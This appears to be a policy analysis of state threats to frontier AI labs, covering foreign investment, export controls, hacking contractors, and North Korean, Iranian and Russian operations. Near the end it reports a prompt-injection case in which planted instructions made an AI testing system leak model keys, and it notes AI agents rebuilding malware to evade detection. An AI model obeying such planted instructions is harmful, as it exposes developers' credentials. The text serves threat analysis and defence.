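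The companies are also hiring people who used to work for intelligence agencies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, has run its corporate security since August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

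Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service chooses and approaches a target, which most software engineers don't. Rosen argues that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the government. Hiring former officers can't replace the assessments, because a former officer has no automatic right to current secret intelligence.

Developers are also tightening security in their offices. OpenAI separates public from private meeting rooms and uses turnstiles and what the newspaper called "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

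### Whether to make security compulsory

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The strongest reason to require more is that a company deciding how much security it needs leaves out the harm a breach would do to others. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that slows down alone to improve security may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

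Anthropic cites the same competition to explain why it won't promise SL4 on its own. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if careful developers pause while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is stronger against a long pause than against better security, since a developer that protects its weights also protects its lead. The argument still supports a common rule, which would slow all the companies it covered.

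*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), compares four ways to raise security in the United States. It draws on expert interviews and a study of seven existing systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
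|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | Congress passes a law, and a new government institute inspects developers and penalises those that fall short | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Government agencies buy only from approved developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies agree standards, and outside auditors check them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
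| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, and the government offers intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues say that only the first approach is likely to produce defences against states, but warn that strict rules could burden small firms, limit innovation and harm American competitiveness. They recommend choosing an approach based on how dangerous one expects advanced AI to become.

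Opponents of strict rules also point to the open research culture that AI companies inherited from universities. If SL4 drove away enough good researchers, the developer could lose more of its lead than it would through theft. Rules limited to the systems that hold weights would do less damage, but they would leave much of the research exposed.

A legal requirement could also lead companies to produce good paperwork without much security. For example, OpenAI had a policy of blocking very new software packages, but the block hadn't yet reached the two computers that the TanStack worm infected. An inspector who read only the policy might have passed the company. The compulsory option includes break-in tests by independent government teams, which would have been more likely to find those computers.

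## Foreign state investment in AI developers

A state can also get close to an AI developer by investing in it. Leading models cost more to train and run than most private investors can afford, and some of the largest investments come from government-owned funds. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing. That is at least $15 billion a year, or half of what the company raised in February 2026.

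Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include *organizational leverage attacks* in their list of attack vectors. In these attacks, an adversary builds financial or legal leverage over an organisation, through investments or grants that look innocent at first, and later uses it to force access. Their example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, used legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets. The example fits the definition only loosely, because prosecutors said that Huawei broke confidentiality agreements with American companies, not that it invested in them. Huawei denies the charges. No public case shows a state using an investment to force an AI developer to hand over secrets.

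### What each kind of deal gives a state

| Deal | What the state could learn | What it could press for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held by a state fund | Finances and plans that the company shares with investors | Favours, in return for joining the next funding round | Shares with few or no votes; investment screening |
| Information rights or a board seat | Budgets, product plans, perhaps security problems | Changes of strategy | Confidentiality duties; excluding the director from sensitive discussions |
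| Joint venture | Designs, suppliers and staff of the shared project | Training for its own engineers, or a wider licence | A separate company with its own network |
| Data centre on the state's territory | Power use, building plans, the equipment itself | Local rules on data and content, backed by control of the electricity | A foreign operator, encryption, keeping the newest models elsewhere |
| Large customer contract | Early versions, product plans, security documents | A custom model, or a copy on its own servers | Access only through an API |

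None of these deals entitles a state to the weights or the source code. Hosting a data centre brings a state physically closest to the weights. Its police could enter the building, and encryption may not fully protect weights in a chip's memory. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law. Such a law would help against ordinary legal demands, but not against a government willing to break its own rules.

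Shares give much less access. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that one special share, which the founders control through a company, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. On those matters, the founders could outvote a state fund that bought every share on the stock market. A trust whose five members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

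Information rights are harder to judge from outside. Private companies often promise large investors regular reports, and these promises usually lapse when the company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath in 2025 that investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. Whether this affects a fund that backs several developers depends on what counts as passive and on unpublished contracts.

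### The Gulf states' holdings

The most active state-backed investor is MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched in 2024 with the AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42. MGX holds stakes in the competing developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Saudi Arabia invests through Humain, an AI company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

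| Date | Developer | What the Gulf investors did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | MGX bought shares from employees in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | MGX and Humain joined a $20 billion round, with $3 billion from Humain |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MGX co-led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | MGX co-led a $122 billion round |
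| May 2026 | Anthropic | MGX joined a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | MGX and other UAE funds discussed investing up to $10 billion; nobody has announced a deal |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | MGX bought more shares when the company listed |

The funding rounds are much larger than the Gulf investors' contributions to them. In February, MGX was negotiating to put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, at most a few per cent of the round, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). GIC (2026), one of Singapore's state investors, co-led Anthropic's May round, and Semafor reports that Qatar's sovereign fund has stakes in Anthropic and xAI.

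Humain invested $3 billion in xAI for what HUMAIN (2026) called a significant minority holding. After SpaceX took over xAI, that holding became about 0.24 per cent of SpaceX, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*. MGX's stake in Anthropic is bigger. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on 19 November. If Anthropic was then worth the $1.5 to 2 trillion that the press had expected, the gain alone equalled 1 to 1.3 per cent of the company.

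Neither holding is large enough to give its owner control, but the size of a stake is a poor measure of an investor's leverage. Kommersant, citing Bloomberg, reports that the $10 billion the UAE funds discussed investing in OpenAI might be part of a round of at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation. The funds would get about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI but supply up to a third of the new money. An investor supplying that much of a round could ask for a lot before signing, and its threat to stay out of the next round would give it more influence than its votes.

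Investors can also make part of the money they promise conditional. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI if the company listed on a stock exchange or created artificial general intelligence. No Gulf investor is publicly known to have similar terms, but a state could in principle tie later payments to something it wanted, such as a local data centre.

### Joint ventures and hosting

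MGX was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the American data centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025, alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. In France it has formed a venture, Campus AI, with Mistral and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. Varghese reports that the partners plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity, with priority access for Mistral. The venture would make MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, part-owner of the buildings that Europe's best-known AI developer depends on. The French state would also be a part-owner and French law would apply, so Abu Dhabi would have much less power over this site than over one in the UAE.

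The division of work at Stargate UAE, the data centre that Iran threatened, is a safeguard because G42 builds the site while OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it. G42 also says it runs American chips under special controls designed to satisfy US export rules. But Tahnoon heads both the company that owns the site and the fund that invests in OpenAI, and he advises the UAE president on national security. He could therefore raise a government request when discussing money, though nobody has shown that he has done so.

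Humain is pursuing hosting and customer deals together. In November 2025 it agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres with xAI and to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for 84 megawatts of AI computing, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Of that, 50 megawatts would serve an unnamed American customer, though this part still needs a final agreement. OpenAI has also held talks with Humain, which Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked Codex about.

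Humain also depends on its American customers, because it plans to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors. Losing a large one would hurt it badly. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain for $2.6 billion, leaving Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund with 51 per cent. In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the analyst Jesse Marks says the deal may mean that Saudi Arabia is lining up its energy, finance and technology institutions behind one AI industry, or that Humain is struggling to attract private money. If Humain is struggling, an American developer could negotiate firmly over security.

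### How the United States screens investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal.

Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some stakes too small to give control, if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Leading AI developers probably qualify. The stake must also give the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions about the technology or data. A fund's purchase of shares without any of these rights usually falls outside the review, even if it is worth billions.

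This gives investors a good reason to remain formally passive, which helps because a fund with no right to technical information can't openly demand it. But the test depends on formal rights, and a developer might do an investor a favour that no contract requires. CFIUS filings are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has examined MGX's stakes.

Investors from the UAE made 24 filings in 2025, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, which covers all industries. CFIUS also considered thousands of deals that nobody had filed, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. It can return to a deal years later, and in July 2025 the president ordered the reversal of a purchase made in 2020.

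The committee now relies less on conditions, which can include limits on technology transfer and controls on where a company stores data. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* counts 15 cases in 2025 that ended with such an agreement, about 7 per cent of full filings, compared with 23 per cent in 2022. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report Highlights Increasing National Security Scrutiny* counts conditions on 25 filings, about as many as in 2024, so the recent fall may be smaller than it looks. A condition that keeps an investor away from a developer's research offers little protection if nobody checks it, and inspectors' visits to check existing agreements roughly halved, from 79 to 40.

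### Chip licences

American export controls give Washington more influence over data centres abroad than investment screening does, because the Gulf states can't build competitive sites without American chips. When a company applies for a licence, the Commerce Department can ask who will use the chips and who will guard them. In November 2025 it approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to each of G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

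In July 2026 the department removed much of this case-by-case check for the UAE, citing the country's help against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need licences for advanced chips. G42 can buy freely for at least nine months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, so it has an incentive to behave well before the arrangement comes up for renewal. Emirati officials have suggested that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would put it more firmly under US law.

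Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that earlier administrations had feared the technology could leak from the UAE to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links with Chinese companies. G42 denied having improper links and said it was removing Chinese equipment. Chinese companies could also gain access by renting the use of chips in Abu Dhabi, without importing any. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German news summary, reports that since 19 November 2026 data centres anywhere have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing on US chips to companies based in China.

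Critics also question whether Washington can judge the UAE impartially. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49 per cent stake. MGX later used the company's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that, in the July rule, the government promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The payments are well documented, but no public evidence shows that they bought the rule, and the UAE's part in the war is a plausible reason for the rule.

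### Whether the money weakens a company's resistance

MGX presents itself as an ordinary investor seeking a return. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, attributes the Anthropic investment to "long-term conviction" in the company's prospects. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX raised its latest fund partly from institutions in Asia, Europe and North America. These investors would lose money if a spying scandal destroyed the value of MGX's holdings or led Washington to cut MGX off. The risk of such losses discourages spying, though less so for a government that values a secret more than the shares.

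The best account of the opposite risk comes from Anthropic, which took Gulf investment after first refusing it on national security and moral grounds. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would now seek the investment. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give the investors some soft power and make them harder to refuse. He planned to accept purely financial investment and refuse any other requests. He still opposed building large training centres in the region.

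It is hard to check whether a company has resisted an investor's influence, because it may drop a policy without being asked if it expects the investor to object. Anthropic has continued to support controls on chip exports to China since taking Gulf money, but this is a weak test of its independence because the UAE can now buy American chips without licences. A public disagreement with Abu Dhabi over something Abu Dhabi cared about would be a better test, and there hasn't been an obvious one.

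### State money in Chinese AI companies

The Chinese state invests mostly in Chinese developers, which raises the question of whether its money turns them into instruments of policy. China launched a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together invested about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in the developer Zhipu. In June 2025, OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion from state-backed investors.

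A very small stake can carry real power if the contract provides for it. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which trains some of China's leading AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. People in China call such holdings special management shares, while foreign investors usually call them golden shares. MGX may own a larger fraction of Anthropic, but it isn't publicly known to have a seat on the board.

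Those who think state money ties companies to state aims can cite these rights, along with the contracts, land and cheap computing that local governments offer alongside their investments. A developer that relies on this support has good reason to use Chinese chips and build what officials want. But city governments often invest to attract jobs and tax revenue, and they compete for the same companies. Hangzhou's investment in Zhipu may reflect the city's economic plans more than the plans of the Ministry of State Security.

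The Chinese state also doesn't need shares in a company to demand its help, since the country's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work. DeepSeek grew with money from its founder's hedge fund, while Zhipu relied heavily on state investors, and Anthropic accuses both of distilling Claude. Two companies are too few to prove much, but a Chinese developer's shareholders seem a poor guide to whether it would copy a competitor or help the security services.

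## Contractors, front organisations and criminals who work for states

States use proxies to act while keeping their distance. The Chinese state can require help from companies it does not own, and it can also hire them. Many of the hackers whom American prosecutors accuse of spying for China worked for private firms. Iran creates fake activist groups, and Russia leaves many criminals alone as long as they steal from foreigners.

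Proxies save a state money because it can pay for one job instead of a permanent team. It can also use people who would refuse a government salary or fail a background check. If investigators catch a proxy, the state can call the attack a private crime. This seldom fools investigators for long, but it makes retaliation harder for the victim's government to justify. But the state loses some control over whom its proxies attack and how well they keep secrets.

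| Degree of control | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Picks the target and gives instructions | Chinese police officers allegedly told a contractor's staff whom to hack |
| Paid | Buys access or stolen data, sometimes only after the break-in | The same contractor allegedly sold stolen mailboxes to dozens of government offices |
| Supplied | Gives the hackers tools, information or protection | Russian intelligence officers allegedly helped a wanted hacker avoid American investigators |
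| Tolerated | Knows about the hacking and doesn't stop it | Ransomware gangs operate from Russia against foreign companies |

### China's hacking contractors

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on GitHub. They included contracts, sales material and staff chats. i-Soon worked mainly for police forces and did some work for the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. A local government paid it just under $15,000 for access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police, and it earned about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Its software for running disinformation campaigns and breaking into accounts on X cost $100,000. Staff complained about their pay in the chats, and in one a manager told a colleague to leave the British Foreign Office alone because a rival contractor had won that job.

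In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees, two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and two members of the hacking group APT27. Prosecutors said that ministry and the Ministry of State Security directed the hackers' work, according to MCAC's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*. The defendants remained at large, so no court has tested the allegations.

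Prosecutors also said that i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. At those prices, the $10 million budget of an operation rated OC4 on RAND's scale would buy access to about 130 to 1,000 mailboxes. The victims were mostly religious groups, journalists and government agencies, and the mailboxes of an AI developer's staff would probably cost more. Even at several times the price, a provincial security bureau could easily afford access to a few researchers' email.

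i-Soon didn't always wait for an order. Prosecutors say it sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then offered the data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. Security Affairs reports that this kind of hacking for profit led to more intrusions around the world and left the victims' systems open to later attacks. A contractor working on speculation has reason to go wherever something saleable is easy to reach. An AI developer could therefore lose research to a company that nobody had told to attack it, and the research could still end up with a ministry.

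Later cases have involved companies that supply much of the equipment for spying. In August 2025 the United States and twelve other countries linked Salt Typhoon, a campaign against telephone companies, to three Chinese firms. A year later the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a group that it says worked for a company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) lists the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army among its customers.

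QTFY's QScan platform searched the internet for vulnerable machines, and its QTRouter platform passed the hackers' traffic through hijacked household devices so that it didn't seem to come from China. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that QScan held more than 200 ready-made attacks and handled over two million tasks on one day in 2024. QTFY also kept the results of nearly ten years of scanning, so when a new flaw became known, its staff could look up which organisations were exposed instead of starting a search. In September 2024 the hackers used zero-days to get into three national laboratories of the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and an American maker of security devices. Officials named no AI developer among the victims.

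This arrangement let QTFY work patiently for years. It had been active since 2018, and the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019. But QTFY had written the same domains into both QScan and QTRouter, so seizing three of them cut off access to both platforms. The domains also tied the group to the 2024 break-ins. Using one set of tools for several customers saves a contractor money, but only until investigators find the tools. Uren doubts that the seizures will have a lasting effect, because a related network of hijacked devices has more than doubled in size since the FBI disrupted its sister network in 2023.

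The Justice Department at first listed the US Senate among QTFY's "victims". The Hacker News (2026) quotes wording that calls the Senate and the agencies only "targets". This fits the court records better because the attempt on the Senate failed. Beijing denies the accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

A ministry's hacking work may also pass through several contractors. ExecutiveGov's *FBI Issues Warning, Seizes Tools Owned by QTFY Hacking Group* reports that QTFY took part in freelance hacking circles and in markets for contracting and subcontracting. The Chinese undergraduates whom Anthropic caught using Claude to find software flaws may have been entering this business. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.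 Their group scouted foreign government networks but did hands-on hacking only against victims in China, which would be odd for a government espionage team but less so for students gaining experience. Anthropic calls the activity espionage but names no customer.

### How theft pays for North Korea

Most North Korean hackers are closer to state employees than to contractors, but a large part of their job is to bring in money. On or about 29 October 2026, a North Korean group that the FBI calls TraderTraitor took more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, according to an FBI statement in TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, dismissed the accusation as absurd, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto*.

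TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total stolen since 2017 at $12.8 billion from 100 thefts, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Five of the thefts account for 71 per cent of the money. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* reports an estimate of at least about $13.5 billion by Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX. The two totals differ mainly in the years before 2026. TRM's figures imply about $5.4 billion up to the end of 2025, while Barnhart started from an estimate of at least $6.75 billion by another firm, Chainalysis.

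Within days of the Binance theft, companies and a blockchain's security council had frozen nearly $2.7 billion of the money North Korea stole. The hackers still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze, which is three to six times what RAND says the country allegedly spends on hacking in a year. Barnhart says the hackers pass their takings to Chinese organised crime groups for laundering, so criminals act as North Korea's proxies at this stage. The whole theft equals 22 per cent of North Korea's economic output in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). Analysts expect the money to help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

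The Binance hack shows why hackers looking for money attack AI software. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports the company's account. In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other programs. Binance noticed and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer's teammates were. In September a false recruiter interviewed a second engineer and set an "assignment" that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's laptop to get into an internal AI tool, through which they reached a third engineer and the first one again. They waited more than a week, then took most of the money in about 20 minutes.

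Programmers' computers hold the keys to both cryptocurrency wallets and source code, and many programmers now install AI tools. The attacks on Axios and Mastra took advantage of this. DL News reports that North Koreans also pose as recruiters for AI companies to collect source code and network access from applicants' current employers. No public evidence shows that they have passed a leading developer's research to their government. But hackers who work for a state would find it easier to pass on stolen research than a private gang would, since they already have a government to give it to.

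### Iran's activists

Handala Hack Team, named after a Palestinian cartoon character, appeared on Telegram in December 2023 and posed as an independent pro-Palestinian group. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) attributes it to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. DomainTools' *Handala* (2026) describes Handala, Karma and Homeland Justice as one operation that changes its name to suit the audience. Homeland Justice has mostly attacked Albania, which hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, while Karma attacked Israel.

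In March 2026 Handala claimed an attack that wiped data at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026) cites news reports that the company sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. Handala has also used ransomware, as a criminal gang would, but Recorded Future thinks the group wanted to cause fear, not to collect payments.

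A front that wants publicity needs well-known victims, and it has reason to announce attacks early and exaggerate them. Handala said it had destroyed 6 petabytes of data and stolen 149 terabytes from three Dubai government bodies. The claims were unverified when Security Affairs' *Iran-linked group Handala claims to have breached three major UAE organizations* reported them. Copying 149 terabytes would take about two weeks even over a fully used one-gigabit connection. AFP's *'Digital fog of war' around Iranian cyberattacks* (2026) reported that more advanced hackers were working out of sight while groups like Handala claimed attacks. Those hackers would be the bigger worry for a developer with secrets to protect.

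There is little evidence that Iranian fronts have attacked AI developers, although channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened technology companies. Technosports' *OpenAI Cyberattack* reported that Cyber Av3ngers, which American officials link to the Guards, claimed to have disrupted OpenAI's services on 22 May by flooding them with traffic. Such an attack doesn't steal anything, and a group can claim an outage it didn't cause.

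Independent groups are also easily mistaken for state fronts. In November 2023 a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for an attack on ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed that abnormal traffic had caused the outages. Many researchers suspected that the group was a Russian front. In October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it and did not allege that Russia had directed them. Kumar (2026) makes a similar point about the pro-Iranian groups, which range from state-run personas to foreign volunteers.

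Recorded Future also links Iran's intelligence ministry to VIPEmployment, an online network that offers strangers money for espionage, sabotage and violence against American and Israeli targets. Recorded Future does not list data centres among those targets, but paid recruits could reach American sites that Iran's drones can't.

### Russia's criminals

The clearest Russian case is the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014. American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and paying two criminal hackers. One of them, Alexsey Belan, was already among the FBI's most wanted cybercriminals. Prosecutors say the officers used him instead of arresting him and gave him information to help him avoid detection. Belan also searched the stolen accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers. The other hacker, Karim Baratov,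 who lived in Canada, pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence. No American court has tried the officers.

More often, Russia seems to do little about its criminals. Ransomware from Russian-speaking gangs often checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil gang after American pressure, so it can act when it chooses.

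Criminals who fund themselves choose victims who can afford a ransom, and they want the money within weeks. They also need the victim to know about the theft, which usually makes them poor spies. Private schemes such as Belan's search for gift cards are another drawback for the state because they give the victim more chances to notice the break-in.

Russia uses its own services for patient espionage. The Russia-linked campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 was consistent with Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. The hackers stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system from a drone supplier and spent several days taking it apart. They stole AI-related technology for a war, but the victim was not a developer of general-purpose models.

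### A market in stolen access

Criminals already trade stolen access to AI tools. Google found that TeamPCP was selling stolen AI credentials to other criminal groups, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Anthropic describes brokers who supply stolen keys to networks that resell access to Claude. The buyer uses computing power at someone else's expense, and the developer's records show the name of the key's owner. An intelligence service could find that false name more useful than the computing power.

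Some Chinese developers use these reseller networks, the transfer stations, to distil American models, so stolen keys have probably helped companies that the Chinese state supports. No public report names a government agency that bought stolen AI credentials. The closest precedent involves stolen access to computers. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that a group linked to the FSB had used Amadey, a criminal network of infected computers, to plant its own backdoors on Ukrainian military devices. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the group had rented Amadey or hijacked it.

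Criminals are also trying to get restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies. The criminal planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system, which caused it to reveal keys to several developers' models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Every attempt failed, but a criminal who gained access could sell it to a government that Anthropic refuses to serve.

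Uren reports that in September 2026 Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. If the police are right, a foreign state is less likely to have run the group. The arrests don't show who bought what it stole.

### Working out who is responsible

Contractors make attribution harder because identifying the hackers doesn't show who ordered the attack. Technical evidence such as shared servers and malware can connect a break-in to a group, but connecting the group to an employer usually takes leaked files, company records or a search warrant. Showing that a ministry ordered a particular break-in is harder still, since firms like i-Soon also hack without orders and then try to sell what they steal. If investigators are 90 per cent sure which contractor did it and 90 per cent sure that the contractor works for a Chinese ministry, but think it was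 as likely to have acted on its own as on orders, the chance that the ministry ordered the attack is only about 40 per cent. It would still very probably be accurate to call the hackers "China-linked".

Some analysts show these differences in their wording. Recorded Future says the Iranian ministry "almost certainly" runs Handala Hack Team, but is only "likely" to run a newer group that claims arson attacks in Israel under the Handala name. The second judgement rests partly on the first, because the evidence for it includes shared links and the way the two groups promote each other.

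Security companies add to the confusion by giving the same group different names. The group behind Handala is also called Void Manticore, Red Sandstorm, Banished Kitten and TAG-145. Adopting a competitor's name would mean accepting its judgement about which attacks belong together, and distinctive names are also good marketing. Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their names in 2025, which helps, but someone who adds up several companies' reports can still count one group three or four times.

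Investigators used to learn a lot from hackers' awkward English, coding style and working hours. AI models write fluent messages in any language and can produce much of the code. The Changsha students' collection agents ran on a schedule, including while their owners were away, so investigators can infer little about anyone's time zone from the hours of activity. In the Russia-linked campaign, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the hackers' malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Anthropic concludes that skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Hackers also share more of their tools. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that many now rent malware, and SecurityWeek notes that two of TeamPCP's programs are publicly available.

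Attackers who use AI can also leave new traces with the company that provides the model. Anthropic could describe a student's internship and job interviews because it had found the group's accounts. Such traces help other investigators only if the company publishes them. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that Chinese developers make attacks harder to trace by not reporting criminal use of their models. He cites an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts over four days. Neither the Israeli company that investigated it nor Taiwan's digital ministry could say publicly which model the attackers had used, and the ministry named no culprit.

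### What "awareness" means

The joint advisory on distillation by NSA, CISA and FBI uses the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also makes the broader claim that the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation as a strategy, likely with the government's knowledge. The broader claim is easy to believe because companies discuss distillation openly. Showing that officials knew about the false accounts and hidden routes would take better evidence.

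Either wording commits the accuser only to toleration, the lowest degree of control in the table, and even that requires officials who knew and could have stopped it. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a private group's conduct counts as a state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but the state's knowledge alone isn't enough. In 2015, a UN expert group including China and the United States endorsed a weaker principle, that states shouldn't knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. It isn't obvious that copying a model's answers is such an act. Either wording therefore supports a diplomatic complaint or sanctions on the companies much better than it supports treating distillation as an operation by the Chinese state.

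### Attacks on Chinese developers

Most of this evidence comes from American companies and agencies, which see attacks on their own customers and networks and have little reason to publish what American spies do. The best evidence of American spying comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the NSA had got into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, now a leading Chinese maker of AI chips. According to press reports in 2014, the agency obtained source code for Huawei's products. Chinese officials cite such operations when they deny their own, but this doesn't answer the specific evidence about i-Soon or QTFY.

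The best-known attack on a Chinese AI developer came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular around the world. On 27 January DeepSeek said it was under "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily limited new registrations, but it did not name a culprit. Researchers at QiAnXin described waves of traffic meant to overload its services, and Chinese state media stressed that attacking addresses were in the United States. The addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible, since attackers use other people's machines, as QTFY's customers did.

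QiAnXin identified two networks of hijacked devices, HailBot and RapperBot, that joined the attack on DeepSeek on 30 January. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running RapperBot, which they said he and others had rented out to customers. Anyone with a modest budget, including a competitor, a DeepSeek customer or a government, could have hired such a network. Nobody has publicly established who paid for the attack, or whether anyone did.
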